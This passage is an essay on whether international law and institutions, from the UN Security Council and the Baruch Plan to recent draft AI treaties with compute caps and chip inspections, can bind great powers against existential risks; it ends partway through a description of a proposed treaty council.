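# Global institutions for existential risk and whether they can bind the largest powers

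## What it takes in law to bind a state

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts risks by how many people they would affect and how severely. He reserves the word "existential" for those that would kill or permanently cripple all or almost all future generations. A war that killed most people but left the rest able to recover would fall outside the definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that the extinction has to be premature, since the laws of physics make humanity's eventual extinction inevitable.

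Humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so Bostrom thinks a natural disaster is unlikely to wipe it out in the next hundred. He expects most of the danger to come from human activity, with advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence among the likely sources. He reported that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the total risk this century were fairly typical among people who had looked into it. He warned that these figures depend heavily on subjective judgment, and they are best read as the opinion of a small group of specialists.

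Human-made risks usually start on the territory of one state. If a laboratory engineers a dangerous pathogen and lets it escape, infected travellers will carry it abroad. If a company trains an AI system its developers cannot control, copies of it can run on computers in any country. The preamble to the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* refers to the devastation that a nuclear war would bring "upon all mankind", including the many countries that had no part in starting it. In each case one government makes the decision and gets any advantage from it, while much of the risk falls on people who cannot vote in that country.

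One proposal is an international body that could overrule a government on matters of existential risk. Such a body would have the most difficulty with great powers, meaning states that others cannot coerce without unacceptable harm to themselves. Today these are chiefly the United States, China and Russia. Whether any body could make them obey depends partly on law and partly on power, and the word "bind" can refer to either. A rule binds a state in law when it creates a duty that the state cannot lawfully ignore, whether or not anyone can compel it to comply. Enforcement means penalizing a state that has broken the rule, or physically stopping it.

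### Consent and exit

International law has, for the most part, no equivalent to a national parliament's power to bind a company without its consent. States take on most of their obligations by agreeing to them, under rules set out in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent, and Article 35 requires the state to accept any such obligation expressly and in writing. If 190 states ratified a treaty capping the size of AI training runs and the United States stayed out, the United States would have no obligations under it.

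The United States has signed the Vienna Convention but not ratified it. This matters less than it might seem, because most of the Convention's rules already applied before it was written. *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in LegaCarta's treaty database, describes it as a codification of established and binding customary law, meaning law that arises from what states generally do and accept as obligatory.

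Custom is also the main exception to the rule of consent. Article 38 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows a treaty rule to bind states outside the treaty once it has become custom. Article 53 recognises a small class of norms from which no state may depart, such as the ban on genocide, but a norm qualifies only if the international community of states "as a whole" accepts it. Neither route looks promising for a new technology, because custom usually takes time to form and a great power that objects from the start can generally exempt itself.

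A coalition also cannot lawfully bind a state by threatening to attack it. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty procured by a threat or use of force that violates the United Nations Charter. The article mentions only force, so it leaves open how much economic pressure states may apply.

States can often leave treaties they have joined, because many treaties contain an exit clause. The most relevant here is Article X of the NPT, since that treaty covers a weapon that could destroy whole societies. A party may withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council, with a statement of those events. The withdrawing state makes this judgment itself, and nothing in the article allows the Council or anyone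 else to reject its reasons, so the clause serves more to warn other states than to prevent withdrawal. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a state follow the rules while it was behind its rivals and give notice once it thought it could win.

Drafters can make a treaty harder to leave by omitting a withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a party cannot withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and even then it must give at least twelve months' notice. But a great power may decline to join a treaty without a withdrawal clause.

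The Convention's remedy for cheating is also awkward for a treaty of this kind. If one party commits a material breach, Article 60 entitles the others, under various conditions, to suspend or end the treaty. One of those conditions fits arms control well. If a breach by one party radically changes the position of every other party, any of them may suspend the treaty for itself. That is fair to the parties that kept their word, but if the treaty exists to stop a race, suspending it leaves them free to race too.

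### A court that needs permission

The International Court of Justice is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, and only states can be parties to its cases. According to the Court's *Handbook* (2019), a sovereign state becomes a party only if it has consented in some manner. It can consent through a special agreement to submit one dispute, a treaty clause that sends disputes about that treaty to the Court, or a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general towards any other state that has made the same declaration. The Court held in the *Corfu Channel* case that a Security Council recommendation cannot replace consent.

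Standing declarations come closest to putting a state in the position of a citizen before a national court. In December 2018, 73 of the 193 parties to the Court's Statute had one in force, 55 of them with reservations. The United Kingdom was the only permanent member of the Security Council among the 73. A declaration is a weak restraint on a powerful state because the state can withdraw it once it becomes inconvenient. By then, another 15 states had withdrawn theirs, nine of them after being sued.

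In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, filed complaints at the Court against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. *Marshall Islands Lose Nuclear Cases* (Sanders-Zakre, 2016) reports that only India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom took part, because the other six, including the United States, Russia and China, did not recognise the Court's compulsory jurisdiction and so did not have to answer. The three participating states denied that any legal dispute existed. On 5 October 2016 the Court agreed with them, so it never reached the question of disarmament itself. The vote was nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases, and the president's casting vote broke an eight–eight tie in the British one.

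Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, each member undertakes to comply with the decisions of the International Court of Justice in its own cases. If the losing state does not comply, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which "may, if it deems necessary," recommend or decide on measures to enforce the judgment. Any permanent member of the Council can veto those measures.

### The Security Council

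The UN Security Council is the one international body with a general power to bind states that disagree with it. Ten of its fifteen members are elected for two-year terms, and the other five are permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The Security Council's power comes from several articles of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, it determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Under Article 40, it may first call on those involved to take provisional measures. Article 41 lets it order measures short of armed force, up to a complete break in trade, transport, communications and diplomatic relations. If it considers those inadequate, Article 42 allows it to take military action by air, sea or land. All members have agreed in Article 25 to accept and carry out its decisions, and Article 103 gives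 their Charter obligations priority over any other treaty, so a government could not cite a trade agreement as a reason to ignore Council sanctions.

On paper, the Security Council could declare the uncontrolled development of some class of AI system a threat to the peace and order every country to stop it. The Charter does not define a threat to the peace, so the Council has wide discretion to decide what counts as one. Article 2(7) protects matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction from UN intervention but makes an exception for enforcement measures, so a government could not block the Council merely because a laboratory or data centre was on its territory. The Charter also has no exit clause.

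The Security Council's voting rule is the obstacle to binding its permanent members. Article 27(3) of the UN Charter requires nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", for any decision that is not procedural. By long practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a decision, but a vote against by any of the five does. A party to a dispute has to abstain only when the Council is acting under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, or Article 52(3), on regional arrangements. Sanctions and military action fall under Chapter VII, which has no such requirement, so a permanent member can veto measures against itself. It can also prevent its own suspension or expulsion from the UN, because the General Assembly can order either only on the Council's recommendation.

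The other members cannot vote this arrangement away either. Under Article 108, an amendment takes effect once two thirds of the General Assembly have adopted it and two thirds of the members have ratified it, "including all the permanent members of the Security Council". Changes recommended by a review conference under Article 109 need the same ratifications. Amendments adopted in 1963 enlarged the Council from eleven seats to fifteen and raised the required majority from seven votes to nine. They rewrote Article 27, which contains the veto, but left the veto unchanged. The Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946, would have removed the veto for violations of atomic controls, but it was never adopted. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, can take up a matter on which the Council is deadlocked, but it can only make recommendations to states on peace and security.

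The Charter also provided for the Council to have armed forces. In Article 43 all members agreed to make forces, assistance and facilities available when the Council called for them, under special agreements that were to follow "as soon as possible". Article 45 called for national air contingents held ready for urgent action, and Article 47 set up a Military Staff Committee, made up of the permanent members' chiefs of staff, to direct the forces. The committee still exists, but the forces were never created because the permanent members could not agree on their size and composition in the late 1940s. No state has ever concluded an Article 43 agreement. When the Council wants to use force, it authorises willing states to use their own, as it did against Iraq in 1990 after the invasion of Kuwait. It can make a military operation lawful, but it cannot carry one out unless members choose to supply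 the troops.

### Two resolutions for every state

For most of its history the Council used Chapter VII against a particular country or in a particular crisis. In the early 2000s it began to use it for something closer to legislation.

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373 on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. The resolution requires all states to make financing terrorism a crime, to freeze the assets of those who commit terrorist acts and to deny them safe haven. A 1999 treaty already contained many of the same rules on financing, but it had not yet entered into force and would have bound only the states that joined. The Council made much of the treaty's content binding on all states in a single vote, and set up a committee to receive reports on what governments had done.

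Resolution 1540, of 28 April 2004, applied the method to weapons of mass destruction. It requires states to give no support to non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to pass and enforce laws against such attempts, and to control the materials involved. Some governments complained that fifteen states were doing the work of a treaty conference, but the resolution passed unanimously and remains in force.

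This is the most useful precedent in the Council's practice for anyone who wants a worldwide rule on AI or engineered pathogens. It shows that the Council can impose a general duty without an end date and without asking each state to ratify it. A great power that voted for such a duty in a moment of alarm could not later withdraw from it alone, as it could from an ordinary treaty with an exit clause, because repeal requires another Council decision, which any permanent member can veto.

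The precedent is seriously limited, though, because both resolutions deal chiefly with private groups that all five permanent members feared. Resolution 1540 expressly leaves rights and obligations under the NPT unchanged, and it did not require any of the five to give up a weapon or programme that it valued. The Council has legislated for the world when its permanent members wanted the same thing, which is little evidence of whether it could bind one of them against its will.

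### The four requirements

A body that could bind a great power against its will would need four things, and it would need them together.

1. A duty that the state cannot easily leave. The NPT falls short here because of its three-month exit. The Charter does much better, as do Council resolutions without an end date.
2. A decision rule that the state cannot block. The Council meets this condition for some 190 countries and fails it for the five permanent members. The NPT has a similar lock on change: under Article VIII, no amendment can pass without the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.
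3. Verification on the state's own territory, meaning inspections and monitoring that show whether it is keeping the rule. Article III of the NPT obliges the states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspection measures of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear material. It places no such obligation on the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA can report a violator to the Security Council, but the Council has no standing inspectorate of its own, and a rule on AI would need one that could get into data centres.
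4. A penalty that the state cannot shrug off. A trade embargo under Article 41 can cripple a small economy. Against the United States or China it would also hurt the countries imposing it, perhaps badly enough that they would not keep it up.

Negotiators can write the duty and the voting rule into a treaty, and both gain legal force if the great powers ratify it. Inspection and punishment also need legal authority, but they depend on whether guards let inspectors in and, if they don't, whether other states will accept the consequences of acting. If the veto were abolished and the Council ordered the United States to shut down a training run, refusal would be unlawful. Other governments would have legal grounds for sanctions, and some American officials might feel obliged to comply, but the run would continue until someone with access to the computers stopped it.

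Courts and sanctions usually come after the breach. This is tolerable in a trade dispute, where the loser can change its tariff or pay, but an extinction could not be remedied afterward. For existential risks, inspectors would have to find a violation before it did harm, and the penalty would have to be heavy and certain enough to deter it. If detection or deterrence failed, someone would have to be able to stop the dangerous work by force, inside a country that others cannot coerce without unacceptable losses.

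## The case for an authority above all states

The most direct way to bind the largest powers would be a body above every government, with enough force to stop any of them. Its supporters start from the claim that a single violation could be fatal. A trade rule still provides most of its benefits when one large country ignores it, because the others can go on trading by it. But if one country ignores a ban on something that could end humanity, the compliance of the other 192 may protect no one.

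Small risks also add up. Suppose three great powers could each build a forbidden weapon or AI system, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that all three comply for fifty years is 0.99 to the power of 150, or about 22 per cent. These figures are invented, and many violations would do no lasting harm, but the example shows why a rule that great powers usually keep may not be good enough. Giving the strongest states a veto makes the problem worse. They have the laboratories, money and computers to cause the disaster first, so a rule that binds smaller states but exempts the United States and China leaves most of the danger in place.

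The American government once proposed an authority of roughly this kind, at a time when it alone had the weapon in question.

### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways to limit atomic energy to peaceful uses. Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, chaired a committee on what the United States should propose. The committee gave the work to five consultants under David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency. The physicist among them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. Historians usually call the result the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

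*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed taking dangerous activities, such as mining uranium and running large reactors, away from states and giving them to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It rejected the more obvious scheme, a treaty in which states promised not to build bombs and inspectors checked compliance. As long as states ran their own mines and large reactors, inspectors would have to work out what each government meant to do with the product. Under the Authority, anyone else who mined uranium or built such a reactor would be breaking the rules whatever their purpose, so inspectors would only have to find the mine or the reactor.

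The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and do all the mining. It would run the refineries, hold the stockpiles and operate the plants that made bomb-grade material, including the American ones at Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would also research atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know of any new route to a bomb. Governments and companies could still run small research reactors, reactors for medical and industrial isotopes and, in time, power stations, but they would need a licence for each and would lease the fuel from the Authority. Its scientists would review the designs and visit the laboratories as colleagues and inspectors, and its geologists could enter any region to look for ore.

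The licensed activities depended on "denaturing", which meant adding an isotope to the fuel so that it would run a reactor but not readily make a bomb. Scientists criticised the idea within weeks of the report's publication. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of the episode written partly with AI in mind, calls denaturing a speculative fix that later experience has not supported.

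The consultants proposed to spread the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries in a "strategic balance" rather than give it an army. If a government seized the plants on its soil, the others would know at once that it was preparing for war, and they could take over the plants on their own soil and prepare too. The plan went further than anything in the UN Charter, but it still relied on the Authority only for warning and left any fighting to states.

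President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of the report but made enforcement central to the plan. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out so as not to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

On 14 June 1946 Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, asked the Commission for an International Atomic Development Authority and for "condign punishments", meaning punishments that fit the offence. He listed five offences:

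- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
- possessing or separating bomb material illegally
- seizing a plant that the Authority owned or licensed
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work
- running a dangerous project without a licence

The treaty would fix the penalties in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. Baruch argued that there would be little time for debate, because a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the possible punishments included atomic attack. The delegates received the speech warmly, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

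Baruch promised that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its full know-how, but only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. The Authority's first big job would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so foreign geologists would enter the Soviet Union while the United States still had its bombs. The consultants had assured Washington that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

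### The Soviet reply and the vote

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with disarmament first. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from the time, his draft agreement would have outlawed the production and use of atomic weapons. It would have given states three months to destroy their stocks and six months to pass laws with severe penalties for violations. The United States would thus have disarmed before any system of control had been shown to work.

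Some delegates objected that this left each government to punish itself. In July Gromyko replied, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, that the Security Council could impose sanctions if necessary. But a permanent member could have blocked this, since the Soviet plan kept the veto. Gromyko also thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

The Soviet position shifted a little in the autumn. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. Molotov suggested permanent control with special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. Both governments now accepted inspectors in principle, but they still disagreed about whether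 a permanent member could block action on the inspectors' findings and whether disarmament or control should come first.

On 30 December 1946, the Commission adopted a report based on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a cable that evening, the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), summarised Gromyko's objections. He said that the report did not place the control system within the Security Council, that its treatment of the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that a ban on the bomb should have come first. His point about the Charter was strong, because a formal amendment would have needed Soviet ratification.

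The ten states in the majority could not put their plan into effect. At Soviet insistence, the Commission answered to the Security Council on security matters, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6, but the Soviet Union did not change its position. It tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

### Why it failed

Zaidi and Dafoe write that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report and spent months on the veto, although it had little strategic importance. Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann all saw that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it whatever the Security Council's voting rules were, and that abolishing the veto would not help if they were unwilling to fight.

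Zaidi and Dafoe nevertheless doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan. They call its failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and opposed foreign inspection on Soviet territory. A Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its policies without "any interference or control from the outside". Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

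American support was weak too. The army was demobilising, and many officials saw the bomb as their main defence against Soviet troops in Europe. Many expected the American monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the good uranium it needed. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda purposes, much as the Soviet Union was.

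This makes 1946 a poor test of the idea. By the end, neither government was seriously trying to bind itself, so a supporter can fairly say that the great powers have never rejected a world authority after an honest attempt to design one. But inspection was an obstacle that had little to do with Stalin's character or Baruch's vanity. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would have learned a great deal about Soviet industry and defences that an enemy could use in a war. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to the Soviet Union's existence.

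Zaidi and Dafoe also list the changes that might have produced a different result, and better drafting is not among them. The Soviet Union could have accepted a junior position in the world, or the two countries could have had fewer conflicts in Europe and Asia. They could have been equal in both conventional and nuclear strength, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find. Their leaders could have feared an arms race far more than they did, or the United States could have stopped the Soviet programme by force. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is one case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one, so their judgment about what Stalin would have accepted is less secure than their account of the American government.

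### Disarming the states first

Baruch's Authority would have had no troops of its own, so a great power with a large army could have defied it. In *World Peace Through World Law* (1958), the American lawyer Grenville Clark and the Harvard law professor Louis Sohn tried to solve this problem by rewriting the UN Charter article by article. Under their version, every country would disarm over about a decade, keeping only police, while the United Nations built up a standing Peace Force. In the early editions, this force was to have between 200,000 and 600,000 professional soldiers and a larger reserve, with a low cap on the share from any one country.

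Clark and Sohn proposed a General Assembly with final authority and seats weighted by population. The four most populous countries of the time, China, India, the Soviet Union and the United States, would have 30 representatives each, and the smallest countries one each. This was a compromise between one vote per state, which would let a majority of very small countries govern the rest, and strict proportion to population, which would give China and India a large share of the seats. An Executive Council would replace the Security Council, and no member would have a veto in it.

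A world army would need enormous strength to coerce the United States as it is, but a few hundred thousand soldiers might be enough if the United States had only police. Clark and Sohn's plan therefore meets all four requirements for binding a great power (a lasting duty, a vote it could not block, inspectors on its soil and a penalty it could not resist), but only once disarmament is complete. In the first few years of the decade of disarming, a great power that changed its mind would still have most of its forces, and the Peace Force would still be recruiting.

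Governments took up a similar idea in 1961. The American negotiator was John McCloy, who had sat on Acheson's committee in 1946, and his Soviet counterpart was Valerian Zorin. On 20 September they issued a joint statement of principles for "general and complete disarmament". States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed to maintain internal order and contribute to a UN peace force. An international disarmament organisation would have inspectors with unrestricted access, without veto, wherever verification required it. The General Assembly welcomed the principles unanimously that December.

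The State Department published its own programme, *Freedom from War*, in the same month as the joint statement. In the last of its three stages, national forces would shrink and the UN Peace Force would grow until no state, including the United States, could challenge it militarily. The programme was official American policy, and President Kennedy presented it to the General Assembly on 25 September.

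McCloy and Zorin had reached agreement partly by leaving out inspection of the weapons that states kept. The United States wanted inspectors to check these at each stage, as well as the weapons destroyed, since counting destroyed missiles reveals little about how many remain hidden. Zorin refused because the Soviet Union regarded inspecting the remaining forces of a state that was still armed as espionage. McCloy dropped the sentence from the joint statement and set out the American position in a separate letter. The same obstacle had arisen in 1946, and the later talks never overcame it. Both governments turned to narrower agreements, beginning with the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963. Historians disagree about how sincere either side was, and a government risks little by making an offer that depends on terms the other side has already refused.

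### Bostrom and Deudney

Later writers have made the case for stronger global governance without tying it to a particular charter. Bostrom calls a world order a "singleton" if it has a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can control its domain effectively and prevent any threat to its own supremacy. A singleton could be a world democracy, a dictatorship, a dominant AI system, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement. The United Nations is not one, because a permanent member can defy it. A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that arise because nobody can make rivals keep their agreements, but it might also be a tyranny that nobody could remove.

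Bostrom's argument for needing something of the sort is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). It can be set out in five steps.

1. Inventing is like drawing balls from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found that anyone could make an atomic bomb from common materials. They could not have known in advance that it would be so hard.
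2. Humanity keeps drawing, and it cannot put a ball back. We are good at inventing things and bad at uninventing them.
3. The world is in what he calls a "semi-anarchic default condition". States have a limited ability to stop their own citizens from doing what nearly everyone condemns. There is no reliable way to solve serious coordination problems among states. And people's motives vary so widely that some would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves.
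4. In that condition a black ball would very probably bring devastation. If individuals could use it, someone eventually would. If it gave states a strong reason to strike first, one of them might do so even though all would prefer peace.
5. The world is therefore safe from black balls only if it leaves that condition. Individuals call for very effective preventive policing, and states call for effective global governance.

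Bostrom defines "devastation" as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. Many such events would be far less severe than an existential catastrophe, so the hypothesis could be true even if humanity's survival does not depend on a world authority.

The first step is the weakest, because nobody can know what undiscovered technologies will make possible. Bostrom offers it only as a hypothesis. The second is more secure, although states can delay some technologies, as he discusses. In the fifth, he claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason in favour of stronger policing and governance, which the dangers of such powers might outweigh, so the step does not prove that humanity should build a world government. "Effective global governance" could also mean a treaty that the great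 powers reliably keep. The case for an authority above them therefore needs the further premise that no such treaty would be reliable enough.

The American political theorist Daniel Deudney supplies part of this step in *Bounding Power* (2007). He starts from the premise that people need government above all to protect them from violence. How large a political unit must be to do this depends on weapons and geography. Cannon could break castle walls, so a lord in a castle could no longer protect his people, and larger territorial states took over the job. Nuclear missiles have now left territorial states unable to do it. The United States can destroy Russia within an hour but cannot stop Russia from doing the same to it. Deudney argues that groups able to destroy one another so quickly cannot be secure in anarchy, meaning without a common government over them.

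The great powers have had nuclear weapons for some eighty years without using them on each other. Many scholars credit deterrence, the fear of retaliation, and conclude that the state system still provides security. The record is consistent with that explanation, but also with luck. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through eighty years without one would still have been about 45 per cent.

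Deudney only partly supports a world authority. He thinks a single centre of power would threaten security as much as anarchy does, and he proposes that states restrain one another through a union with divided powers. His model is the early United States, where the states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. Such a union could bind its members in law but would be much less able to subdue one that resisted, as Americans found when the Civil War began in 1861.

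### Recent versions

Proposals to replace or rewrite the Charter have continued. In *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*, Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff (2020) drew heavily on Clark and Sohn and proposed replacing the Security Council with an executive council without a veto, alongside an assembly with weighted votes and a standing international peace force. Civil-society groups have also campaigned for a Charter review conference under Article 109. The General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can together call one without the agreement of the permanent members, though each of the five could still block its results.

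Reformers could get around this by writing a new treaty, as the founders of the United Nations did in 1945 instead of amending the Covenant of the League of Nations. But a new treaty would leave out any great power that declined to join.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis (2023), proposes the closest thing to a Baruch Plan for AI. A single international organisation would have the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI, and governments would forbid everyone else to do so. This copies the consultants' central idea of 1946. If only one body may lawfully train such systems, inspectors who find a large training run anywhere else do not need to determine its purpose.

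The copy is imperfect because AI has no exact counterpart to uranium. Advanced chips come closest, but private companies already own very large numbers of them and use them for ordinary business. Zaidi and Dafoe list several more differences. AI has far more civilian uses than atomic energy had in the 1940s, the knowledge is more widely spread, and monitoring would probably disrupt industry more. No AI disaster has shown the public the danger as Hiroshima did with atomic weapons. But they also thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other and had less sharply opposed interests than Washington and Moscow did in 1946.

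Even people who take the danger seriously differ over whether to revive the plan. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for controls on AI, treats Baruch's failure as a sign that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. The group wants governance frameworks that make it easier for countries to give it up. Signore Galilei's blog post on superintelligent AI, *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), concludes from the same history that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

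### The transition problem

All these plans require the great powers, the states that the authority most needs to bind, to create it. It can coerce them only after they have given up the means to resist it, and until then they are free to refuse.

They also have to create it in stages, and each stage has to be safe for everyone in case the next never comes. This is hard when two rivals judge their safety by their relative strength, because a breakdown that left one better placed than before would leave the other worse placed. The Acheson-Lilienthal report left the bombs and plants on American soil during the transition, which protected the United States against a breakdown but gave the Soviet Union little protection. Gromyko's sequence would have left the United States similarly exposed. Both sides could accept only a schedule that kept the balance between them roughly constant, and they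 would first have to agree on what the balance was. This is why equal strength is important in Zaidi and Dafoe's list.

AI may make such a schedule harder to write. A country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, so it can give some up without much danger. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop adding to a country's power. If they are right, a government with even a small lead will be reluctant to hand it over, and its rival will be reluctant to agree to a freeze while it is behind.

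One reply from supporters of a world authority is that governments might agree to it before they know who will win the race, when each has as much to fear from losing as to hope from winning. That is plausible, but this period is short, and governments have trouble recognising it because they tend to overrate their chances. In 1946 American officials were confident that their monopoly on nuclear weapons would last a long time, but it ended three years later.

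A severe shock might also change what governments will accept. Zaidi and Dafoe find that Hiroshima and the end of a world war made radical schemes respectable enough for officials who would normally have dismissed them to take them up. But much of that support was shallow and soon faded, even though the world had just seen two cities destroyed. With an existential risk, the shock would have to come from something short of the full disaster, because nobody would survive the disaster itself to carry out reforms.

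One power could also impose the authority on the others. In the late 1940s, some Americans wanted to use their country's monopoly on nuclear weapons to force the Soviet Union into a system of control. Trying this against a state with nuclear weapons could start the war that the authority was supposed to prevent. A treaty signed under an unlawful threat of force would be void under the Vienna Convention, and the victor would be subject only to an authority it controlled.

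The most hopeful precedent is the American union, which began by consent and later became compulsory. The original states ratified the Constitution voluntarily between 1787 and 1790, and when eleven states tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, the federal government brought them back by force. So states can create an authority that later binds them against their will. The American states shared a language, had recently fought a war on the same side, and had no rival among them that could destroy the rest within hours. Even with these advantages, more than 600,000 people died in the war to enforce the union. A world authority that developed this way would have to start as a treaty that the United States and China chose to ratify while they were still strong enough to refuse.

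## The case for a treaty body built on great-power consent

Many people who want limits on dangerous AI would be content with such a treaty and do not want it to lead to a world authority. They accept that the largest powers will refuse to take orders, but they think those powers might agree to equal limits if each helped run the system and could check for itself that its rivals were complying. Such a treaty would be self-enforcing, meaning each party would find it worthwhile to join and comply without any authority above it.

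Whether such a treaty could work depends on what governments believe. If leaders in Washington and Beijing both think that an uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at every mental task, would kill them no matter who built it, neither has a reason to cheat. The treaty then mainly has to keep each from wrongly suspecting the other. But if one of them thinks it could control the system and use it to dominate the world, the treaty has to restrain a party that wants to break it. Researchers have published several draft treaties and proposals for agencies since 2023, which differ most in how they would handle a great power that wants to break the agreement.

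### Limits on training, research and chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer the fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with fifteen articles and a commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

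The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations that chips perform. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval in advance, and smaller ones would need none. The ceiling is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies could keep running those models, but could not give any of them more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

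A cap on computation weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² within five years, and anyone could then train it without seeking approval. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research on better AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that inspectors would struggle to check compliance with this ban, because a few people with ordinary computers could do some of the research.

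Chips are easier to find than ideas. Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴. The owners would keep their chips and use them for permitted work while inspectors, cameras and sensors monitored them. If the inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

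The draft treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's intent. The 1946 consultants chose much the same rule for uranium.

The draft would subject the great powers to far more inspection than the NPT does. American and Chinese inspectors would enter each other's data centres, including government ones. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors, although the paper cautions that other countries might think this unfair.

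### A council of two

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would keep the registers of chips, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits. The Council could act only if both members agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

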